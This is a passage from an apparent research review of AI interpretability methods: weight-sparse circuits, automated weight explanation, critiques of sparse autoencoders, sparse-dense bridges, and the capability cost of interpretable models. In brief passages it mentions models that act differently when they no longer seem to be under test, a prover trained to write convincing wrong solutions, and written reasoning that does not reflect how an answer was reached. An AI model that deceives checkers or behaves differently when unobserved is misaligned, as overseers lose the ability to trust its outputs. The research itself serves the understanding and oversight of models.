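Suppose that the value is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the switch happens at an average of 0.15. (These numbers are invented.) Ten tokens into a flat list, with one opening bracket, the average is 0.10 and the model correctly chooses one closing bracket. With two opening brackets in ten tokens, the average is 0.20 and it correctly chooses two. But the circuit measures how common opening brackets are, which is only a rough guide to how deep the list is. This explanation predicts two kinds of error:

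| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One bracket | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets | One |

Gao and colleagues found both errors in their model. Long nested lists caused failures in the complete model as well as the pruned circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicted failures on inputs unlike those the researchers had used to find the circuit. The result also supports the hope that researchers can learn about dense models by studying sparse ones. But somebody had to work out what the circuit computes to find the errors, because the sparse weights alone didn't reveal them.

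Ideally, researchers could find circuits without choosing a task first, since nobody can write test examples for a behaviour they haven't thought of. They would have to start from a node and follow its connections, so Gao and colleagues counted the edges that connect the parts of each circuit to the rest of the network.

| Circuit | Parts | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons and 2 attention channels | 41 |
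| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The string circuit uses only 9 of its 41 edges, so someone who started from its nodes would also have to consider 32 edges this task doesn't need. Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this, but much less optimistic about the bracket circuit. Their simplified account of the bracket circuit leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add 1,217 edges and bring the total to 1,500.

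Some nodes also aren't monosemantic across the training data, and some carry information in how strongly they are active, as the bracket average does. A label such as "nested list" wouldn't fully explain such a node. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to involve extremely large circuits, which people may need automated tools to understand.

### Automating the explanation of weights

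Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method for testing single weights is a step towards such tools. After removing a weight, the software collects the positions that account for 90% of the total change in the predictions, with eight tokens of context on each side. A language model then uses these to write up to 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that returns true or false for a given position.

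To score a rule, the software calculates how much of the damage disappears when the weight is active only where the rule applies:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, that repairs 0.9 of the damage. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that repairs 0.1 of the damage. The rule's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.75.

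One weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`. Restoring it at only those tokens repaired all the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else repaired none. In another case, a neuron's nine incoming weights had separate rules, including ones for numbers of one, two and three digits. The neuron's activations had suggested only that it detects numbers. A person didn't have to inspect each weight to produce the finer description.

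Many of the rules check only the current token, and even the longer ones rarely look beyond two or three neighbouring tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found none that keeps track of something across a text, such as whether a string is still open. Python rules also can't easily express what a passage means, so weights with a more complicated role count as unexplained. The measured rates therefore depend partly on the method. They also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four tested models stayed the same.

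The measured share of interpretable weights also depends on how many samples of text researchers test. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports that 17–35% of nonzero weights are interpretable in the sparse models and 5–9% in the dense ones. These figures match the longer paper's rates for a single sample of new text, which are higher than its rates for rules that held up across ten samples. Stable differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models but only 47% in Pythia-70m, where about half of the apparent differences came from the choice of text. Automated explanation evidently works better on models trained for sparsity, but it is still analysis after training.

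### The objection that the explanations aren't tied to the computation

Madsen and colleagues argue that post-hoc tools are structurally weak because nobody trained the model to make their explanations valid. A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input matters, often measures the effect of tiny changes rather than the changes people care about, such as deleting a word. SAE features may reconstruct an activation without being units that the model computes with. A model's written reasoning may be plausible but unconnected to how it reached its answer. Steerling-8B, by contrast, uses its named concepts in calculating each score.

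The underlying problem is identifiability, meaning that several explanations can fit the same observations equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 128 known artificial features. A TopK SAE that could keep 20 features active at a time recovered 98.4% of the 128, but one that could keep 50 active recovered only 23.4%. Researchers cannot look up the right number of active features for a real language model.

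Korznikov and colleagues posed a more direct challenge by comparing partly random SAEs with fully trained ones. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. One version kept the encoder fixed at random values, and another did the same with the decoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

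These SAEs also nearly matched trained ones on metrics other than interpretability. On sparse probing, which tests how well a few SAE features can identify a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text, the best of them scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the trained ones. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

The editing result is a particular problem for defenders, because they usually cite interventions as proof. In this test, researchers might replace some of the SAE's feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. Researchers train a mask to select which of the tens of thousands of features to transfer, so a successful edit may combine directions that the model doesn't use as separate features.

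The soft-frozen SAE has a freely trained encoder, and its decoder can still learn quite a lot, so saying that random SAEs work as well as trained ones would overstate the result. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature it was originally unrelated to. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the main model in these tests, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

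The versions with a completely fixed part did worse on several measures. They explained 58–60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the corresponding trained SAE. At the higher numbers of active features, a fixed random decoder scored 0.57–0.62 for editing, while the trained SAE scored 0.72–0.74. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Training therefore improves SAEs, but several standard metrics barely depend on whether it has moved their features close to the model's own.

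### How defenders can answer

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Defenders can reply that researchers should use better tests, and that the results don't necessarily apply to other tools. The experiments didn't include transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on. The Jacobian lens starts from effects on the model's output, so Madsen and colleagues' complaint about features that merely reconstruct activations doesn't apply to it. Arora and colleagues' circuits are made of the model's own neurons.

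Researchers can also make interventions more informative. Suppose an activation is 10, the SAE reconstructs it as 8, and one feature contributes 3 of those 8. If researchers switch the feature off and insert the new reconstruction, the activation falls from 10 to 5. The feature accounts for only 3 points of that drop, and the SAE's reconstruction error accounts for the other 2. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the feature's 3 from the original activation, which gives 7, so that the test measures the feature's effect without the SAE's error.

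An intervention can change a model's output as expected and still mislead researchers about how the model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be illustrated with a model that has two activations. The first is +1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second affects the output but is normally 0. A researcher who believes that sentiment lies along the diagonal between them edits a negative review's activations by adding 1 to both. This moves them from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second activation is no longer 0, even though the model hadn't been using that activation to process sentiment.

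If a model has two routes to the same answer, switching off one may have no effect even though the model normally uses it, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the route doesn't matter. They therefore need to test alternative routes and predict side effects before claiming to have found the mechanism.

An explanation built into a model still needs to be tested by intervening on the model. Steerling-8B's concepts are part of its computation, but their names may be wrong. Basu and colleagues found that editing the relevant concepts corrected medical mistakes no better than editing random ones. Madsen and colleagues' criticism is stronger against explanations that nobody has tested by intervening than against post-hoc analysis in general.

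The evidence that post-hoc tools are useful is mixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues compared ways to control the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. The simpler method, steering with the difference between average activations, scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap. SAEs may still be better for exploring a model when researchers don't yet know which concept they're looking for.

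Post-hoc methods have already revealed useful information about production models, such as concealed behaviour that appears when a model no longer represents its situation as a test. The evidence so far suggests that these methods are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out, because they give an incomplete picture of the model. For example, an attribution graph doesn't show why attention moves information, and the Jacobian lens leaves out most features.

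### Connecting sparse and dense models

Researchers don't have to choose between sparse structure and existing models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix *W* as the product of two sparse ones:

*W* ≈ *AB*

An algorithm can approximate a trained model's weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices, *A* and *B*. It chooses their nonzero values, up to a fixed number, so that *AB* has nearly the same effect as *W* on a sample of the model's real activations. Each unit between *A* and *B* connects to only a few inputs and outputs, and researchers can switch units off individually to find a circuit.

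Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders and another trained decomposition, after matching how well each replacement preserved the original model's predictions. Their method needed less than 1% as much data, and its circuits typically needed fewer connections to reach the same performance. The result held in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, far larger than any weight-sparse model Gao and colleagues trained. But Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, where they also had to retrain the nonzero values because the errors accumulated. Fewer connections also don't guarantee that each unit represents an understandable concept.

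Gao and colleagues instead train a complete sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connect the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back. The encoder multiplies by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, while the decoder only multiplies by a matrix. Each bridge is therefore like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. Unlike ordinary SAE features, these channels come with sparse weights that compute each layer's activations from the previous layer's.

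The sparse model learns to predict text as usual, with three additional losses:

- The translation loss penalises differences between the converted activations and the real ones, in both directions.
- The dense-to-sparse loss applies when the dense model processes the first layers, a bridge converts the result, and the sparse model finishes the computation. It penalises any difference from the dense model's normal predictions.
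- The sparse-to-dense loss does the same when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

The last two losses matter because accurate translation alone wouldn't ensure that the sparse layers perform the same computations as the dense ones. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. A transformer with four attention and four MLP layers has 2⁸, or 256, such mixtures, so Gao and colleagues use only those with a single switch between the models.

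They tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model through its sparse partner. In the first test, the prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes double from single marks and calculated how the channel's activation would differ if the string had opened with a single mark. The bridge converted this difference into a change to the dense model's activations. As they increased the strength of the change from 0 to 1, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

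The second test used code ending in `return True`. The model should write a new line after `return True` but a colon after `while True`. Gao and colleagues chose a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `while`, `if` or `except`, and set it to the value it would have after `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test. They interpret this as a partial edit of how the dense model represents the type of line.

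The results suggest that some concepts in the sparse model correspond to something the dense model represents. They don't establish that both models compute those concepts the same way, since an edit can succeed through an unusual mechanism. The researchers also chose both channels by hand and call the work preliminary.

Gao and colleagues propose applying bridges to the most capable models by training the sparse partner only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining everything the model does, and the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. To do so, a bridge would also have to carry over the reasons for a behaviour, which is harder to check than whether one edit changes the next token.

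## What interpretability costs in capability, and whether the cost grows with scale

To measure the tradeoff between interpretability and capability, researchers can give an ordinary model and an interpretable one the same computing power and compare their performance, or match their performance and compare the computing power each needs. Estimates for interpretable language models range from a few per cent more computation to 1,000 times more.

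### Rudin's argument

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand, so developers should look for one.

Suppose 10 million models come within 1% of the best possible accuracy on some dataset. If one in 100,000 is simple enough to understand, developers have 100 to choose from. If only one in a billion is, there are probably none. The argument holds only if the set is large and understandable models are reasonably common in it. Madsen and colleagues cite Semenova and colleagues (2022), who found that these sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures.

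Rudin made the argument mainly for structured data, such as a table with columns for a person's age and number of previous arrests. These columns already mean something to people, and a short list of rules often predicts as well as a complicated model. One likely reason is that the columns don't contain enough information to predict the outcome well, so many models reach the same limit on accuracy. But a language model has to build meaningful features out of tokens, and it hasn't reached such a limit, since its loss keeps falling as developers add computing power.

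The weight-sparse models partly fit Rudin's claim, since a more interpretable model of equal accuracy existed, but that model took far more computing power to train. For language models, the trade-off seems to be mainly between interpretability and computing power.

### Sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. The estimate is a rough range, not a fitted trend, so it doesn't show whether the ratio grows with scale.

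Much of the inefficiency of sparse models comes from the hardware. AI chips do most of their arithmetic in special units that multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. In the sparsest models, only about 16 of the 16,384 weights in a 128 by 128 block are nonzero, so nearly all of the units' multiplications would be by zero.

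Software can instead pick out the nonzero weights and process them on the slower general-purpose units. With 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, it does a thousandth of the multiplications at about a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory it could be 60 times faster. But fetching scattered numbers from memory is slow, so the real gain would be smaller. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind can never fully match the efficiency of dense ones.

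Training also requires extra compute and memory. The algorithm has to calculate an update for every weight, including those currently at zero, to determine which will be large enough to keep. This means multiplying two dense matrices, however sparse the model is. The standard optimiser, Adam, also stores two running averages for each weight, and training suffered when the researchers kept these only for the most important weights. Because the network starts out dense, sparsity also helps little early in training.

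Gao and colleagues had designed faster software for some of these steps, but using it throughout training would have required changes that slowed their experiments. One of them later called the range of 100 to 1,000 "quite pessimistic" for this reason. He thought parity with the best training methods was unlikely, but further work could narrow the gap a lot.

Faster software wouldn't solve every problem of scale. Training on more text made the models better at predicting code but, unlike widening the network, generally made their circuits larger. How scaling up affects interpretability may therefore depend on whether developers add neurons, nonzero weights or training text, and capable models need a great deal of all three.

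### Sparse activations

Korznikov and colleagues measured the cost of sparse activations more systematically. Across their 35 models, the final loss closely followed a power law in *M*, the width of the MLP layers, and *K*, the number of neurons that can be active for one token:

loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Doubling the width *M* lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving the number of active neurons *K* raises it by about 1%. To keep the loss constant as *K* falls, *M* has to grow in proportion to *K*^(−0.4), because the ratio of the two scaling exponents, 0.015/0.038, is about 0.4. Reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 therefore requires layers about 8^0.4, or 2.3, times as wide.

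The disadvantage is larger in comparison with a dense model. The model Korznikov and colleagues studied in detail has MLP layers eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss. Each layer must calculate all 8,192 activations before choosing the largest eight, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token. It then needs the outgoing weights of only those eight neurons. The dense layer, with 1,024 neurons, needs about 0.5 million multiplications in total. The sparse layer therefore takes four times as much computation if the software skips every zero, and eight times as much if it doesn't.

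Korznikov and colleagues hope that larger models can avoid much of this penalty. They point to mixture-of-experts models, which divide a wide layer into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. This design routinely allows layers to be 8 to 64 times as wide without a proportional increase in computation. But mixture-of-experts models select blocks before calculating the activations, whereas the sparse model selects neurons afterwards. Someone would have to combine the two methods and check that the neurons were still interpretable.

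The power law doesn't show whether interpretability reduces capability more as models grow, because all 35 models are small and differ only in their MLP layers. The formula also can't hold at every width, because it implies that a wide enough model would have almost zero loss, and no model can predict text perfectly.

### Named concepts

Madsen and colleagues directly tested whether named concepts reduce capability more at larger scales by training ordinary counterparts to their smaller concept-module models. For each of four computing budgets, they tried several model sizes and estimated which gave the lowest loss. They then measured how quickly this lowest loss falls as the budget *C* increases.

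| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | loss ∝ *C*^(−0.060) | loss ∝ *C*^(−0.070) |
| Diffusion | loss ∝ *C*^(−0.053) | loss ∝ *C*^(−0.072) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the difference as a "small, fixed" offset for each type of model and conclude that the capability lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale. But the offset is a difference between exponents, so the gap in loss isn't fixed. The exponents imply that models with concepts improve faster, so any gap should shrink and eventually reverse.

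This result is probably too optimistic. The researchers used the same library of 33,732 concepts for every model, and in the smallest model the concept module accounts for 89% of the parameters. Small models with concepts therefore do unusually badly, which exaggerates how fast performance improves with scale. The researchers also say their experiments span three orders of magnitude of computing power, but the budgets they list differ by a factor of only 31 for models with concepts and about 50 across all models.

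The extra computation is easier to establish, because Madsen and colleagues give a formula for it. The main cost of the concept module is 12 × *d* × *n* operations per token, where *d* is the length of the hidden state and *n* is the number of named concepts. Adding the smaller cost of the unknown concepts gives these figures for four of their model sizes:

| Parameters without the module | Operations per token without the module | Operations added by the module | Increase |
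|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 0.15 billion | 0.29 billion | 191% |
| 87 million | 0.90 billion | 0.47 billion | 52% |
| 1.5 billion | 11.3 billion | 1.1 billion | 10% |
| 5.7 billion | 38.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 4% |

The relative computational overhead falls because the transformer grows while the library stays the same size. But a more capable model may need more concepts, and Madsen and colleagues want to reach millions. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, as in Steerling-8B, a million named concepts would take about 49 billion operations per token, roughly as many as the rest of the model. The overhead therefore stays small only if the library grows much more slowly than the model or someone finds a way to search it with less computation.

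These figures don't include any drop in performance at equal computing power. Even a small drop can take much more computing power to recover. Suppose an ordinary model has a loss of 2.00 and one with concepts, trained with the same computing power, has a loss of 2.02, which is 1% higher. If the loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.060), the developer needs 1.01^(1/0.060), or about 1.18, times the computing power to close the gap. If the loss were 5% higher, the developer would need more than twice the original computing power.

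### Steerling-8B against ordinary models

The best way to measure how much capability a full-size model loses by being interpretable would be to train an ordinary model with the same data and computing power as Steerling-8B, but Madsen and colleagues didn't report such a model. They predicted from their small models that Steerling-8B's loss would be 2.61, and it was 2.72. The prediction is fairly good, but on their exponents for diffusion models the difference corresponds to about a factor of two in computing power. The prediction also doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done.

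They compared Steerling-8B instead with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the other models' average of 57.8. It beats Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but is well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3) and LLaDA 8B (61.8), which is also a diffusion model.

Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek depends on one benchmark, the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K. Without it, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, Llama 2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. Steerling-8B's GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during mid-training, when Madsen and colleagues added much more mathematics and code to the training text and masked less heavily. The comparison evidently reflects choices about data and training as well as the capability lost to the concept module.

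After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B did worse relative to other models, averaging 33.6 on six benchmarks while five comparable models averaged 45.4. The concept module might be partly responsible, but so might Steerling-8B's smaller training budget or differences in how developers trained the models to follow instructions. These results show that a model with named concepts can be useful. They rule out a loss of capability anywhere near that caused by sparse weights, but not a smaller loss.

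### Readable solutions

Researchers have also measured how much capability a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easy to check. This differs from making the model's internals interpretable, because a correct and readable solution need not describe how the model found the answer. The comparison is still useful because the training constrains only the text the model writes.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with a model that could write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

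They then trained the model, the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when the prompt told it to be helpful, and with incorrect solutions when the prompt told it to be sneaky. They repeated this over several rounds, each time training a new verifier on solutions that included those from earlier provers.

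By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's. The prover was substantially more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

Some of this loss of accuracy may come from the training method. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to make convincing mistakes. The result also depended on the verifier's size. Verifiers with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power worked well. A verifier with only a ten-thousandth produced a weak prover with poor legibility, and one as large as the prover produced an accurate prover whose solutions were hard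 to check.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose training for correctness and legibility separately. They first train a solver only to be correct, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that they are easy to check, while keeping the same answers. If the translator does keep the answers the same, no accuracy is lost, but the developer has to train a second model. This resembles post-hoc analysis because the explanation comes from something added to a model that wasn't trained to be readable.

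### Why the estimates differ

The methods constrain very different amounts of the model.

| Method | What it constrains | What researchers held equal | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Nearly every weight | Capability | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Sparse activations | Activity of MLP neurons | Loss | MLP layers 8 times as wide |
| Sparse attention, added after training | Connections between tokens | Original model | Loss higher by about 0.02 to 0.04 |
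| Named concepts | The step from hidden state to output | Model size | About 4% more computation per token at 5.7 billion parameters, plus any loss of performance |
| Readable solutions | The written solution | Starting model | Lower accuracy than training only for correctness |

Sparse weights reduce capability substantially because they change how the whole network computes. Named concepts reduce it much less, partly because the transformer can still compute the hidden state in any way that works. Removing the residual from the named-concept method tightened the constraint and reduced capability further, as the comparison between the two methods would suggest.

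The methods differ in how efficiently they run on existing chips, as well as in how much they constrain the model. Sparse weights run inefficiently on these chips, but better software could reduce that inefficiency without making the model any less interpretable. A constraint based on a correct guess about structure could even improve capability, but none of the methods in the table has shown such a gain over ordinary training with the same computing power.

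No experiment has yet established how the cost changes for the most capable models. The evidence is most encouraging for named concepts, where the relative computing overhead falls as models grow if the concept library stays the same size. For sparse weights and activations, researchers have compared models of different widths but haven't measured the cost over a wide range of capability.

### What the cost means for adoption

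A developer who competes on capability could probably accept an overhead of 4%, but a factor of 100 would be much harder to accept. If an ordinary training run costs $100 million, an equally capable weight-sparse model would cost $10 billion, and every answer would cost about 100 times as much to generate. With the original $100 million, the developer would get a much weaker model. The researcher who called the range pessimistic equates a factor of 100 with about one generation of GPT models.

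He thinks even a model that far behind would be extremely valuable for research. This makes sparse training a plausible project for a laboratory with a research budget, even if it doesn't replace ordinary training.

Some researchers hope to recoup the investment, because an interpretable model might reveal how to build more efficient ones. The same researcher doubts this, because he expects ordinary capabilities research to improve efficiency far more for the same effort. If he is right, developers will need another reason to invest in sparse models, such as a safety requirement or customers who insist on explanations.

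Competition therefore favours the methods that constrain a model least. A company could add named concepts with little loss of capability and truthfully advertise that every output comes with an explanation in terms of concepts, even though most of the model's computation remained as hard to understand as before. Developers don't face this problem in the settings Rudin had in mind, because a model simple enough to understand completely may also be the cheapest to build and run.

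## Whether a better interpretability score means better understanding

Developers who give up computing power or accuracy to make a model more interpretable need to know whether it worked. They usually judge by a score, such as an L1 penalty or the size of a circuit, and training or pruning has often optimised that same score.

As the earlier example of rescaled activations showed, an L1 penalty can fall while the network's output stays the same. It can also fall without anything becoming sparser. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives the inputs 3 and 1 through weights of 2 and −1 has an activation of 6 − 1 = 5. If its incoming weights are multiplied by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10, the activation falls to 0.5, which lowers the L1 penalty on it, but the neuron is active on the same inputs as before and contributes the same amount to the output.

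| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 2 and −1 | 0.2 and −0.1 |
| Activation, which is also its L1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.4 | 4 |
| Contribution to the next layer | 2 | 2 |
| Active neurons (L0) | 1 | 1 |

The same thing happens for every input, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by that number. The L1 penalty falls tenfold, but the neuron is active on the same inputs as before, so its activations are no sparser.

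Researchers prevent this by fixing the scale of the outgoing weights. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the standard objective for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which normalises each feature's vector of outgoing weights. Shrinking a feature's activation then reduces its contribution and makes the reconstruction worse. Gao and colleagues instead limit the number of nonzero weights, which rescaling doesn't change.

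Fixing the scale still leaves a smaller distortion. Suppose a feature's correct activation is 5, its outgoing weights have length 1, and λ is 1. If the SAE gives the feature an activation of *h*, the loss is (5 − *h*)² + *h*. The correct value gives a loss of 5, but 4.5 gives 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75, so training pushes the activation below its correct value. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that L1 penalties shrink activations in this way. Newer SAEs avoid it by computing which features are active separately from how strongly they activate, or by fixing the number of active features.

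### A replication of the sparse circuits

Gao and colleagues' main measure is the number of edges in a circuit, which rescaling can't reduce. But their pruning algorithm searches an enormous number of possible circuits for a small one that performs the task, and the one it finds could perform the task differently from the full model. In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme rebuilt the whole method and reported a test of this possibility.

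The researcher trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. In the first, the model has to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she" rather than "he". In the second, it has to continue a phrase such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun that refers to the first person named. In the third, it has to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

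The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, and the researcher could describe how each one seemed to work.

The researcher then changed the first task into nonsense, making the correct continuation "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training on stories would not teach a model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few, and anyone who saw only the circuit might conclude that the model had learned this rule.

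Circuits for the real tasks also differed from the models they came from. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the pruned circuit it spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still works because its remaining nodes are strongly active on names and almost nowhere else, but it doesn't show how the full model finds the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original, and another distinguished questions from other sentences only after pruning.

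The most informative test used the second task. The researcher pruned on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so two rules would give the right pronoun:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. In "when Leo was at the store, Alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right on 89% of sentences with different genders and 81% of sentences with the same gender, so it must mostly have used something like the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In many of those 77, the circuit gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched. These circuits had captured only the second rule, even though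 they met the target.

Part of the problem resembles the rescaling of a neuron. Before the output layer, the model applies LayerNorm, which rescales a list of activations to a standard overall size. Suppose the full model's nodes add 5 in the direction that favours the right answer, in a list with an overall size of 50. Rescaling the list to a size of 1 turns that 5 into 0.1. A pruned circuit might add only 1 in that direction, but if the overall size has dropped to 2, rescaling turns that 1 into 0.5. A few weak nodes can therefore look sufficient because pruning has removed the activity that used to outweigh theirs.

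When the researcher fixed LayerNorm's rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger for the same loss. On sentences with matching genders, the circuits did better in the larger of two models but, to the researcher's surprise, worse in the smaller one, so LayerNorm can't be the whole explanation.

The researcher concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, but says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. The results also may not fully apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because the researcher set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. With averages, however, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit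 also correctly predicted errors in the full model, which is evidence that doesn't come from pruning. The claim most in doubt is the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, because it depends on the pruning algorithm finding the right circuits in both models.

### How to repair the pruning method

Pruning can produce a circuit for a nonsense task when it removes only one of two nodes whose effects largely cancel. Suppose that after a male name, one node adds 6 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 7, so together they make "is" slightly less likely. If pruning deletes only the second node, the circuit strongly favours "is", although the full model does not. A large network contains many such pairs, and a search that rewards low loss will find the useful ones.

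Another researcher, who saw similar effects when pruning a different kind of graph, proposes deleting different subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of deleting them all at once. If those nodes don't matter, the circuit should work whichever of them are present. In the example, the node that subtracts 7 would be present in about half of the tests, and the circuit would fail those tests.

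The subsets can be random, or an opposing algorithm can choose the ones that do the most damage. If that algorithm could choose a different subset for each input, it could exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the researcher makes it choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs.

The replication recommends that researchers first agree on a good measure of faithfulness, then change the pruning algorithm to optimise for it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Finding that measure is hard. The replication tried counting how many of a model's 20 most important nodes appear in the circuit, where a node is important if deleting it alone raises the task loss a lot. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and seemed only to keep the activations in their normal range, so a low score didn't clearly mean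 that the circuit was wrong.

### Raising a neuron's selectivity

Researchers also optimised measures of readability before anyone trained weight-sparse language models. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, studied image classifiers and a measure called class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

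selectivity = (favourite − others) ÷ (favourite + others)

A neuron whose activation averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Such neurons appeal to researchers because a single word seems to explain them. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average selectivity to the training loss, with a coefficient that could reward or penalize it, and trained 20 networks at each coefficient value.

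Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every model and dataset tested, even when the reward was small. Penalizing it did little harm. One network kept the same accuracy when its selectivity was cut by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2 percentage points when selectivity fell almost to zero. Reducing selectivity in another network raised its accuracy by more than 2 percentage points.

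The penalty might have lowered selectivity in individual neurons only by spreading the same class information over several of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity, and found that selectivity had fallen in those combinations too.

Selectivity captures only one way of being understandable, so these results don't show that understandable neurons are bad for a network. A neuron that detects fur might have an average activation of 0.9 on dogs and 0.45 across the other classes, many of which are also furry animals. Its selectivity would be only 0.33, though "fur" describes it perfectly. Rewarding selectivity would push the network to replace this neuron with one that detects only dogs. That would raise the score, but the network could lose a concept that people recognise and that helps it identify many classes.

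### Readable neurons that may hide other features

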